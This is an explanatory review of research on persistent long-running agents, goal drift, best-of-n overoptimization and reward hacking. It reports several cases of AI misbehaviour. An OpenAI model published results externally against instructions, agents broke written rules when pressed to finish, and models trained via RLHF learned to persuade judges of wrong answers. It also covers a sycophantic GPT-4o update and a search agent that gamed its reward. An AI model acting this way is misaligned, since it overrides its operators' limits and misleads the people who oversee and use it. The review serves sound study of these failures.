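### Persistence when a task hits a limit

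In July 2026, OpenAI described problems with an internal model designed to work unaided for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a technical restriction, but this one often kept trying and sometimes acted outside its limits. In one case it published results outside the company despite instructions to share them only internally. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says that persistence gives models "more opportunities to take unwanted actions". It also warns that each action in a sequence can look acceptable even when the outcome is not.

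OpenAI paused access to the model, then built new tests based on the incidents and added a monitor that examines the whole run and can stop it. It found that its models retained instructions less well on long runs, and that training them to retain instructions made them follow those instructions for longer. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the following weeks.

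OpenAI's account describes both persistence and forgetting. Persistence gives an agent more chances to break a rule, and forgetting makes it more likely to break one at each chance. But OpenAI gives no rates, so we can't tell how much each contributed. It also changed the training, tests and monitoring together, which makes it hard to credit the later improvement to any one of them.

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, tested how pressure to persist affects rule-breaking. They gave four models three office tasks that could not be finished without breaking a written rule. One was to shrink a set of records below a size limit when too many of them had to be kept for legal reasons. The agent could always stop and report the problem. In half of the runs without a user, the researchers told the agent not to leave the task unfinished, and urged it to continue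 up to six times if it tried to stop. With this pressure, the violation rate rose from 29.2% to 58.3%.

Extra chances alone could account for this increase. An agent that stops and gets six more prompts has seven chances to break the rule. If each chance carried an independent 29.2% risk, 91% of runs would end in a violation, well above the actual figure. There is slight evidence that the agents also became more likely to break rules. The one commercial model broke none in 48 runs without the added pressure, but broke them in 27.1% of runs with it.

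Supervision by a simulated user helped only when the user asked the models to justify each completed step. Still under pressure to finish, the three open-weight models broke the rule in 41.7% of runs with this user. When the user instead expressed trust and told them to carry on, they broke it in 65.3% of runs, about as often as with no user (68.8%). Lee and colleagues chose tasks that nobody could finish within the rules, so we should expect far lower rates in ordinary work.

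### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

An agent's context also fills with its own mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) studied how these mistakes affect later steps. Models received a list of words, each with a number, and on each turn had to look up the number for one given word and add it to a running total. Most models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models tested, answering without reasoning, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error.

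Accuracy on individual turns also fell over time. The researchers counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so one early mistake couldn't make every later turn count as an error.

To find out why accuracy fell, researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, controlled the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. Even with an error-free history, the smaller models did worse than on the first turn, which shows that the longer context alone reduced their accuracy. Accuracy fell further when the history contained more errors, although its length was the same. Models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect after an error-free history but still did worse after one with errors.

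Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. A language model learns in training to continue text plausibly, and the plausible continuation of a series of wrong answers is another wrong answer. The experiment is strong evidence that errors cause further errors, because the researchers controlled both the errors and the length.

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on, even when every earlier answer was wrong. In their reasoning, these models worked out each turn afresh without referring to their previous answers. Their earlier reasoning traces were also missing from the context, which may have helped. For a Gemma 3 model without reasoning, keeping only the most recent turns in the context improved accuracy. Telling models to check their previous total had mixed results.

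It is less clear how often this happens in practical work. The researchers read notes on failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. Many of these agents repeated unsuccessful actions. But an agent may also repeat an action because it can't find a better one, and the researchers couldn't edit the run histories to check which was the cause.

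### Drift from an assigned goal

Agents may copy earlier decisions as well as earlier errors. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had models manage simulated investments. The instructions set a lasting goal, such as low carbon emissions, but told the agent to pursue profit first until it reached a target. They varied the length of this first phase, then measured how far the agent's investments departed from the lasting goal.

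All four models drifted more after a longer first phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet barely drifted after 64 steps and over 90,000 tokens. The agents were generally worse at selling their old investments than at choosing suitable new ones.

The researchers then replaced the first phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Drift was mostly much smaller, so length alone can't explain it. In another version, they kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies with random text, and drift increased with the number of these replies. Arike and colleagues conclude that agents imitate the pattern of their earlier behavior, though they call this evidence only suggestive. An agent that copied the random text would also get the maximum drift score without adopting another goal.

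An update, *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026), found that newer models hardly drifted over 30 steps, despite messages pressing them to abandon their goal. The researchers then had these models take over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning mostly continued in the wrong direction, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini returned to the assigned goal.

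Some of this inherited drift may come from the investments the new agent took over from GPT-4o mini, rather than from a change of goal. The score counts everything the agent holds, so an agent that understood the goal but didn't sell those investments would still score badly. GPT-5 mini's drift disappeared when the instructions were explicit that existing investments counted too. *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict* (2026) also lists accumulated context as a possible factor in programming tasks, along with outside pressure and the model's own values.

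If newer models stay on course after a good history but not after a bad one, the risk of failure during a long run may depend less on its length than on whether something has already gone wrong. Failures would then cluster in certain runs, and an average failure rate per step would be misleading.

### Search agents that give up early

Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in web search. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, they tested four open-weight models on difficult research questions. As runs got longer, the agents increasingly gave up or offered a wrong answer that they admitted was uncertain, long before they ran out of context. On BrowseComp, a set of questions that require extensive web searches, 58.2% of GLM-4.7's runs ended in one of these two ways.

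The difficulty of the questions could explain this pattern. The researchers also found that, among runs of similar length, agents gave up more often when a larger share of their steps had made no progress. Among runs with a similar share of such steps, agents gave up more often in the longer ones. Difficulty could explain these results too. But agents also gave up on questions that they answered correctly in most other attempts, so at least some of them stopped too soon.

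Telling the agents to keep searching had almost no effect on how often they gave up or gave an uncertain wrong answer, reducing GLM-4.7's rate from 58.2% to 57.8%. Replacing the record of earlier searches with a summary each time the record reached a set length worked much better, cutting that rate to 1.4% and raising accuracy from 33.8% to 49.0%. The shorter context also let the agent make more than twice as many tool calls, so part of the benefit came from the additional searching.

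Many of the runs in which the agent no longer gave up still failed. With summaries, 41.6% of GLM-4.7's runs ended without an answer, up from none, mostly because the agent used up its 100 turns or its context. An agent that stops early and admits it couldn't find the answer may be better for the user than one that searches three times as long and returns nothing.

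## Choosing the best of many samples with an imperfect judge

A developer can also ask a model the same question many times and keep the answer that a scoring program rates highest. Scoring programs make mistakes, and each extra sample is another chance to draw an answer that the program overrates. More samples would never do harm if the program always recognized the best answer. In some tests, the chosen answer gets better at first and then worse as the number of samples grows. Whether this happens depends on the kind of mistakes the program makes.

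### Best-of-n and KL divergence

Best-of-n draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. The score usually comes from a reward model, a language model that developers train on pairs of answers to predict which one people will prefer. This score is the proxy reward, and the true reward is what people actually want.

To compare different amounts of selection, researchers measure how far the chosen answers differ from what the model would normally write. They use KL divergence:

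D(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log(P(x)/Q(x))

Here Q(x) is the probability that the model writes answer x, P(x) is the probability that x is the answer finally chosen, and log is the natural logarithm. If selection doesn't change these probabilities, D is zero. If a model gives two answers equally often and selection always keeps the same one, D is log 2, or about 0.69.

For best-of-n, the usual formula is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

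The formula follows from ranking all possible answers by proxy score, from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). A single random answer is equally likely to have any rank u. The best of n answers has rank u with density nu^(n−1), so the KL divergence is the average of log(nu^(n−1)), which equals log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. For the best of n answers, log u averages −1/n, which gives the formula. The KL divergence is about 1.4 for 10 samples and 5.9 for 1,000.

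The derivation assumes that no two answers tie. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the true KL divergence stops growing when there are few possible answers. With ten equally likely answers, it can't exceed log 10 (about 2.3), however many samples the developer draws.

### A large reward model in place of people

Measuring the true reward with human judges would take a huge number of ratings, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the judges with a reward model with 6 billion weights. They had it choose between pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, to predict its choices. They then selected answers with a small model (the proxy) and scored them with the large one (the true reward).

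They also tried reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights so that answers with a high proxy reward become more likely. With both methods the true reward rose, peaked and fell, while the proxy reward kept rising. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these curves fitted the true reward:

best-of-n: R = d(a − bd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b log d)

R is the gain over the starting model. The constants a and b differ between the two methods and between proxies. Roughly, a describes how fast the true reward rises at first, and b describes how strongly further optimization reduces it. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = a/(2b), and the other method's curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1).

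Suppose a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-n. The first formula then gives:

| Samples (n) | KL divergence | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The first ten samples provide most of the benefit. Past the peak, answers get worse only slowly, because d grows with the square root of log n. In this example, a developer who draws 1,000 samples instead of 147 pays about seven times as much for a slightly worse answer. It would take about 24 million samples to lose the whole gain.

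Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still predicted the true reward well when they tested it up to n = 60,000. This is better evidence for the formula than a close fit to the data used to choose it. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right for very small d, because its slope approaches infinity as d approaches zero.

Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the true reward fell less. More training data also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size predicted the large model's choices barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the selected answers, but training on the same comparisons four times instead of once didn't. The size of the model writing the answers mattered less. A model with 6 billion weights gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion, but the true reward peaked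 at almost the same KL divergence for both.

KL divergence is a poor way to compare reinforcement learning with choosing the best of many samples, because reinforcement learning changed the model much more for the same gain. When the researchers plotted true reward against proxy reward instead, the curves for the two methods looked similar, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. Reinforcement learning can also lead to reward hacking as training continues.

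The main limitation is that the "true" reward came from another model, so the experiment measures how selection exploits the differences between a small reward model and a large one. In practice, selection can also exploit differences between what human raters choose and what they want, and these might be larger.

### Random errors bring diminishing returns

Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being reliable once people start aiming for it, is a familiar explanation for such results, though its simplest version doesn't predict a decline.

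Suppose a judge's score is U = V + X, where V is the true reward and X is random error. V and X are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and variances v and w. Among answers with score u, the average true reward is

u × v/(v + w)

If the variances are equal, half of a high score is real quality and half is luck, so an answer that scores 2 is worth 1 on average. The highest of n scores averages m√(v + w), where m is the average maximum of n standard normal numbers. The expected true reward of the chosen answer is therefore

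m × v/√(v + w)

m is 1.54 for 10 samples, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000. If both variances are 1, the true reward is 1.09, 1.77 and 2.29 respectively. Each tenfold increase in samples adds less than the one before. The chosen answer is always worse than the one a perfect judge would pick, but more samples never make it worse. Gao and colleagues point out that independent errors of this kind can't explain the falling curves they found.

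Some researchers suspect that selection finds answers unlike those in the proxy reward model's training data. If longer answers were usually better in that data, the model may learn to score longer answers higher and then overrate answers that are far too long.

### When errors cause a decline

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the judge's errors are independent of quality and have a heavy enough tail, answers with extremely high scores are on average no better than a random answer, because an extreme score is almost always due to an extreme error. A distribution has a heavy tail if extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve.

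If extreme errors are rarer, as with normal errors, the true reward of the highest-scoring answers eventually grows without limit as samples are added, but it can fall first. In an invented example, a judge scores quality perfectly except that it mistakenly adds 10 points to 1% of answers. With 10 samples, the chosen answer has an average true quality of 1.39, because usually none of them is overrated. With 200, the average drops to 0.83, because the judge usually overrates one or two answers and picks one of those. With 1,000, it returns to about 1.5, because the judge overrates about ten answers equally and picks the best of them. Heavy-tailed errors prevent this recovery, because there is always a chance of a still larger mistake.

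Kwa and colleagues also showed that limiting KL divergence doesn't protect against heavy-tailed errors. Suppose the chance that a model's answer scores above t is 1/t², so one answer in a trillion scores above a million. If training raises this to one in 100,000, the average proxy reward rises by at least 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.00015. Nearly all the model's answers are still only as good as before, and those scoring above a million can be worthless.

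The reward models the researchers tested didn't appear to have this problem. Scores from the reward model Starling 7B-alpha on 16,000 texts written by a Llama model were roughly normally distributed. The researchers also searched for texts with unusually high scores. A model that wrote the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would have raised the average proxy reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13. A more powerful search might have found worse errors.

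Kwa and colleagues therefore attribute the decline that Gao and colleagues found to errors that depend on an answer's quality. In one of their examples, true quality is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The judge is exactly right about answers more than one standard deviation from the average, but adds normal errors with a standard deviation of 2 to all the others. These errors average zero and have thin tails, but the highest scores still go mostly to ordinary answers that the judge overrates. By direct calculation, true quality averages 0.74 among answers that score above 1, but only 0.34 among those that score above 3. Kwa and colleagues say this average approaches 0 as the cutoff keeps rising, but it actually rises slowly toward 1, the top of the range where the judge makes errors. Their main point still holds, because quality would rise without limit if the errors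 were the same size but independent of quality.

### How comparison data limits the gain

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped but had no simple formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If K is the largest KL divergence allowed and M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, the achievable gain in true reward grows in proportion to

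√(min{log M, K})

The proof combines two limits, both of which assume that the true reward of answers is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. First, raising the average reward by g requires a KL divergence of at least g²/(2σ²), so a budget of K allows a gain of at most σ√(2K). Second, M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and provide no information about the rest. Even if the comparisons revealed the exact rewards of those 2M answers, the best choice would be the maximum of 2M normal values, which is at most about σ√(2 log 2M) above average. The full version replaces M with pM, where p is the share of answers relevant to a given question.

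The researchers also show that a developer can get close to this limit. With M comparisons, the developer can compare every pair among about √(2M) answers, which ranks them completely. The guaranteed gain then depends on the logarithm of √M, which is half the logarithm of M, so for large budgets the guarantee is within a factor of about √2 of the upper limit.

To test the formula, the researchers used a reward model with 70 billion weights as the true judge and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion weights on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They drew up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions and recorded the highest average true reward across all values of n. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak. They trained only the two smaller proxies on noisy comparisons, a third of which differed from the true judge's preference. In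 those tests, the formula explained about 95–96% of the variation.

These results clearly rule out gains proportional to M or √M, which explained 57% and 80% of the variation for the smallest proxy. They are much weaker evidence for √(log M) over log M, which explained 99.0%. That difference was statistically significant only for the two larger proxies. Each question had 300 comparisons, so adding comparisons also meant adding questions, and the gains may depend on the variety of questions as much as on the number of comparisons.

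This formula levels off where Gao and colleagues' curve falls, because the two describe different things. Gao and colleagues fix one proxy and track the true reward as n increases, including its decline after the peak. Aouad and colleagues study only how the height of the peak rises with more comparisons. Once K exceeds log M, their formula gives the best result anyone could achieve with the data, which stays level because a developer can always stop optimizing. A developer who continues may still lose the gain.

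The proof also uses an ideal proxy, whose score for each answer is the average true reward given all the comparisons. Answers that this proxy scores at 2 have an average true reward of 2, so choosing a higher-scoring answer can't lower the expected true reward. Real reward models' scores aren't guaranteed to match the average true reward in this way.

### Checkers that pass wrong answers

In programming, a developer can replace the reward model with a set of automatic tests and draw answers until one passes. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan studied what happens when the tests miss errors in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024). They used the original tests of two programming benchmarks to select answers, then checked those answers with much more thorough tests. One task asked for the positive numbers in a list. A program that wrongly turned decimals into whole numbers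 passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

More attempts can't remove this kind of error. Suppose 20% of a model's attempts at a task are right and another 5% are wrong but pass the tests. The first attempt to pass then has a 20 in 25, or 80%, chance of being right, however many attempts came before it. Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed. Some of these models would be less accurate even with unlimited attempts than GPT-4o was with one.

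Across a whole benchmark, the share of accepted programs that are wrong rises with the number of attempts. Models solve the easy tasks within a few tries, so later attempts go to hard tasks, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. If 1% of attempts at a hard task are right and 2% are wrong but pass, two thirds of the programs accepted for that task will be wrong.

Whether this makes more sampling harmful depends on how bad a wrong answer is. If a wrong program is no worse than none, extra attempts can only help. Stroebl and colleagues scored a correct program as +1, no program as 0, and a wrong program as a loss. When a wrong program lost 4 points, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama models shown. When the penalty was high enough, it was better not to try at all. When the penalty was low, the best limit varied a lot between models, and the researchers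 couldn't explain why. Extra attempts don't carry this risk when the judge is a mathematical proof checker, because it accepts only valid proofs.

More recent work extends the analysis to judges that give a score instead of a pass or fail. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, compare the highest score among the right answers with the highest among the wrong ones. Suppose right answers score higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers vary more. With few samples, the higher average usually decides which answer wins. With many, the most overrated wrong answer does. If both sets of scores are normally distributed, the wrong answers catch up at roughly

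n = exp((difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²))

If right answers score 1 point higher on average and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, this happens at about 7 samples. If the second is 1.25 instead, it takes about 3,000 samples. So a small change in the judge can determine whether a developer ever sees a decline.

Yano and colleagues applied six reward models to 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem-model pairs. Right answers scored higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers often varied more. In some settings, accuracy leveled off or fell with more samples, even though the chance that at least one was right kept rising. This can happen without heavy-tailed errors because the size of the judge's errors depends on whether the answer is right.

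### Voting when the most common answer is wrong

Majority voting needs no separate judge because it scores each answer by how often it appears. It fails when the model's most common answer is wrong. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 40% of the time. The majority is right about 25% of the time with 11 votes and 2% of the time with 101, so adding votes makes the result more consistent but less accurate. If the question instead had many possible wrong answers and the model spread its mistakes among them, the right answer could win with 40% of the votes, and more votes would help.

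An average over many questions can hide this harm. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on 60 yes-or-no questions and 40% of the time on another 40. Taking the majority of 101 votes instead of a single vote raises its overall accuracy from 52% to about 60%, but lowers its accuracy on the second group from 40% to 2%.

In *On the Overscaling Curse of Parallel Thinking*, Wang, Zhang and Wang (2026) found both patterns when they tested four real models on seven sets of questions with up to 128 samples. On some questions, accuracy fell toward zero as the number of votes increased, and on others it rose toward 100%. Overall accuracy mostly improved because the gains outweighed the losses. The average question needed only 6% to 50% as many votes as the number that worked best for its whole set, depending on the model and the set.

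The researchers trained a small program to predict the best number of samples for each question from the model's internal state before it answers. This cut both running time and memory by more than half while changing accuracy by less than 2%. The main benefit is efficiency, because a single sample is still usually wrong on questions the model usually gets wrong.

### More cautious selection

The simplest remedy is to draw fewer samples, but a developer who can't measure the true reward doesn't know how many to draw. Yano and colleagues estimate the best number from the judge's scores alone. They divide the scores into a high group and a low group, treat these as the scores of right and wrong answers, and apply their formula. They always draw at least 32 samples, because the formula is unreliable for small numbers. With the reward model that showed the most frequent declines, this method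 improved accuracy on problems where ordinary best-of-n got worse, and it used fewer samples. The method can't help if the judge scores wrong answers higher than right ones on average.

Another approach is to rely less on the single highest score. Soft best-of-n picks an answer at random, with better odds for higher scores. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) describes Best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number of samples. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested soft best-of-n on models that control robots, with 75 candidate actions per choice. The benefit was modest, because no setting was best for both completing tasks safely and avoiding violations across all the types of scoring error tested. Using several reward models also reduces reward hacking without eliminating it, as *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) notes, and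 it requires more computation.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, offer a method with a mathematical guarantee. They first analyze how far ordinary best-of-n can fall short of a good way of answering. Leaving out constant and logarithmic factors, the shortfall is at most

C/N + √(Nε²)

N is the number of samples, and ε² is the judge's average squared error on the model's ordinary answers. C measures how rarely the model writes good answers, and is 100 if they make up 1% of its output. Drawing more samples reduces the first term, because the model is more likely to write a good answer, but increases the second. A judge with a low average error can still be badly wrong about a few answers. If ε is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the judge could be wrong by 0.1 on one answer in 100, or by 1 on one answer in 10,000. In the second case, 10,000 samples will probably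 include such an answer.

Their alternative, called pessimistic selection, gives each answer a weight of

(score − λ)/β

or zero if the score is below λ. It then picks an answer at random in proportion to these weights. The developer sets β, and a larger value makes the choice more cautious. The method calculates λ so that the weights average 1. No answer's weight can exceed the highest possible score divided by β, so a single overrated answer among thousands has little chance of being picked. Once there are enough samples, the shortfall is at most about

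√(Cε²) + βC + ε²/β

N doesn't appear in this expression, so the guarantee doesn't weaken with more samples. With the best β, the shortfall is about √(Cε²), and the researchers prove that no method can do much better in the worst case. Performance that starts above the guaranteed level can still decline with more samples, but not below that level. The best β depends on C and ε, which the developer usually doesn't know.

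The next table compares the methods using Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, with up to 8,192 samples. It gives the percentage improvement in accuracy over a single answer.

| Judge (billions of weights) | School mathematics: best-of-n | School mathematics: pessimistic | Harder mathematics: best-of-n | Harder mathematics: pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4) | −5.6 | +0.9 | +3.3 | +3.4 |
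| Gemma-RM (2) | +4.1 | +5.6 | +15.4 | +18.4 |
| Llama-RM (3) | +12.1 | +12.0 | +41.7 | +41.5 |
| Armo-RM (7) | +13.1 | +12.4 | +21.7 | +26.7 |

Pessimistic selection prevented the loss with the weakest judge, but most of the other differences are within the margin of error. The comparison also favors pessimistic selection, because the researchers chose the best β for it but not the best number of samples for best-of-n. Replacing the judge made a larger difference. On school mathematics, pessimistic selection improved the result with the weakest judge by 6.5 points, while switching from the weakest judge to the largest improved ordinary best-of-n by 18.7 points.

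## More training steps: when the reward rises and the behavior worsens

A developer who draws too many samples can draw fewer next time, but training against the same imperfect judge changes the model's weights. More training usually improves a model, but in several documented runs the reward rose while the model got worse at what people wanted. A flaw in the reward explains most of these cases, and extra steps did harm mainly by giving the model more opportunity to exploit it.

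### How training differs from selecting samples

Best-of-n can only pick from answers the model already writes. If the judge wrongly gives a high score to one answer in 10,000, a developer who draws ten answers per question will almost never see it. In reinforcement learning, that answer gets a high reward when it does appear, and the next update makes it more likely to appear and be rewarded again. If each step doubled its odds, it would go from 0.01% of the model's output to about 45% in 13 steps.

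The change stays in the weights and affects every later user. It can also spread beyond the training task, because the model uses the same weights for everything. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a trained model with 14 billion weights that scored 16.7 points above the original in one test, but 23.6 points below it on the same benchmark with reasoning turned on. A developer can go back to an earlier checkpoint, but only after noticing the problem.

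During training, the number of steps and the distance from the starting model usually increase together, so either could appear to cause a decline in behavior. The reward may also favor the wrong behavior from the start. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, attribute reward hacking partly to rewards that omit some of what people want, and partly to optimization strong enough to exploit the omission. Researchers can separate these causes by limiting the distance while keeping the number of steps fixed, or by repeating the training with a corrected reward.

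### Training directly on people's preferences

In standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer trains the language model against a reward model to increase

average reward − β × (KL divergence from the starting model)

A larger β keeps the model closer to where it started. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) and similar methods skip the reward model. They adjust the weights to increase the following quantity for each pair of answers that people have compared:

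β log(p(preferred)/p₀(preferred)) − β log(p(rejected)/p₀(rejected))

Here p is the probability that the model now gives an answer, and p₀ is the probability before this training.

These methods have no separate reward model to exploit, but Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall in quality, as reported in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion weights to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants, IPO and SLiC, at seven values of β. They measured quality by how often GPT-4 judged a model's summary better than the one in the dataset.

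Each run went through the data once, so the number of steps didn't depend on β. The win rate still rose and then fell as the models moved further from their starting point, which is good evidence that distance matters even when the number of steps is fixed. Runs with loose limits on distance did best after a quarter of the data, then got worse as they moved further away. The researchers tested only a few checkpoints per run, so the true peaks may have come somewhat earlier or later. The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to reinforcement learning also fits these curves, but a parabola in the square root of the KL divergence fits about as well.

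The DPO formula suggests how this can happen. If the preferred answer becomes half as likely as before and the rejected answer a twentieth as likely, the quantity above still rises, by β log 10. The lost probability goes to other answers, including some that nobody compared. This isn't always bad, since win rates in the study at first improved as the preferred answers became less likely, and fell only later.

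One possible cause is a bias toward long answers, which DPO tends to amplify, but adding a correction for length didn't remove the decline. The training method and the size of the model made more difference. DPO always favors a wider gap between the two answers, whereas IPO penalizes a gap wider than a set target. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately with all three methods, but the largest showed little or no decline over a full pass through the data with IPO.

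### Answers that persuade people

GPT-4 was the judge in that study, but a model trained on human approval might also learn to fool people. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), with questions about long stories and with programming problems. For the stories, a model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The researchers trained it against one of two reward models, based either on general preferences or on people's judgments of such arguments. For programming, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests for each problem, because people checking programs tended to write simple tests.

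The researchers hired 35 people to judge the story answers and 10 students to judge the programs. The judges had 3 minutes for each story question and 10 for each program, and they earned more for correct judgments. They approved more of the models' work after the models were trained, although its accuracy barely changed.

| Task and reward | Increase in approval | Wrong answers that people approved, before → after |
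|---|---|---|
| Stories, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Stories, judgments of arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | up 18.3 points |

On the story questions, the trained models invented or selected evidence to support wrong answers. The comparison covers only the start and end of training, so it doesn't show how the effect changed with the number of steps.

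Later work casts doubt on the story results. In the ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll examined the study's code and found that it cut the stories from an average of about 5,000 tokens to 482 during training. GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened stories lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models were never given the stories. The model could rarely find the right answer and the reward models couldn't identify it, so training could improve little except how persuasive the argument sounded.

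The critics then repeated the training with the general reward model. They supplied the missing text, used a newer language model and asked it to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% as the reward increased. When they restored the shortened stories but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text explains most of the failure to learn, while the older model or the prompt probably contributed to the original decline.

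In a reply published with *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues defend the setup as realistic because many developers shorten inputs to save computation and busy human judges can't check long documents. That is a fair reason to study weak judges, but a reward model with no access to the story is weaker than a person with three minutes to consult it. The critics didn't repeat the human study or the programming experiment, in which about 30% of the problem descriptions exceeded the length limit. The original study remains evidence that training can produce persuasive errors when the reward can't detect them, but it provides little evidence of how often ordinary RLHF does so.

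### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o on April 24, 2025, and started withdrawing it four days later because the model had become noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and newer training data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the new reward probably made the sycophancy worse.

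This is evidence about changing the reward rather than about more training alone. OpenAI doesn't blame the number of steps, and it changed several things at once. To test the effect of more steps, it would have had to keep training with the old mix of rewards and see whether sycophancy increased.

The checks before release missed the problem. Standard tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the update. The trial relied largely on users' ratings and preferences, so it had the same weakness as the new reward. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but none of OpenAI's release checks tested specifically for sycophancy, and the company released the update. It has since said that sycophancy can block a release even when other measures look good.

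### A search agent that earned points for wrong answers

An automatic grader doesn't prefer flattery, but it can still measure the wrong thing. Verma trained a model with 4 billion weights to answer questions by searching Wikipedia text. The reward was

F1 + (points for using the retrieved text) − (penalties for extra searches, repeated searches and invalid commands)

F1 measures how much the answer overlaps with the correct one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Verma weighted the points and penalties separately, and they applied whether or not the answer was right.

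At step 500, the agent answered about 26.8% of new questions correctly and its reward was rising. At step 1,000, the reward was about 0.50, but accuracy had fallen to about 19.9%. The agent was making only about one search per question. Some questions need several, so the agent may have answered some incorrectly because it was avoiding the penalty for extra searches.

Verma writes that reward and accuracy diverged at step 1,302, but the table for the same run shows that they had diverged by step 1,000. At step 1,302, the run collapsed into overlong text that the length limit cut off. Verma doubled the limit, and the collapse returned at step 1,416.

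The solution was to make the behavior points depend on the answer:

reward = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (behavior points)

Here σ(F1) is 1/(1 + exp(−F1)), and the behavior points combine the bonus and penalties. A completely wrong answer now earns nothing for good behavior, and a completely right one earns 73% of the behavior points. In an invented example where each answer is either completely right or completely wrong, one strategy is right more often and another follows the search rules better.

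| Strategy | Average F1 | Behavior points | Original reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Better search behavior | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.24 |

The original reward favors the less accurate strategy, so more training would move the agent toward it. The new reward favors the more accurate one.

Verma reports that the new formula stopped the reward hacking. In a later comparison, an agent trained with the behavior points but without this condition still got worse, though it didn't collapse. The flaw in the reward therefore explains the loss of accuracy better than it explains the collapse. An agent rewarded for F1 alone made too many searches and collapsed by about step 600.

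The size of the fall in accuracy is uncertain. Verma first compared checkpoints on only about 36 questions from each dataset. With six datasets of that size, a fall of 6.9 points would be about 1.7 standard errors, which could plausibly be chance. When Verma later used 500 questions per dataset, one checkpoint's score on a set of trivia questions dropped from 66.7% to 55.6%.

### Misbehavior outside the training task

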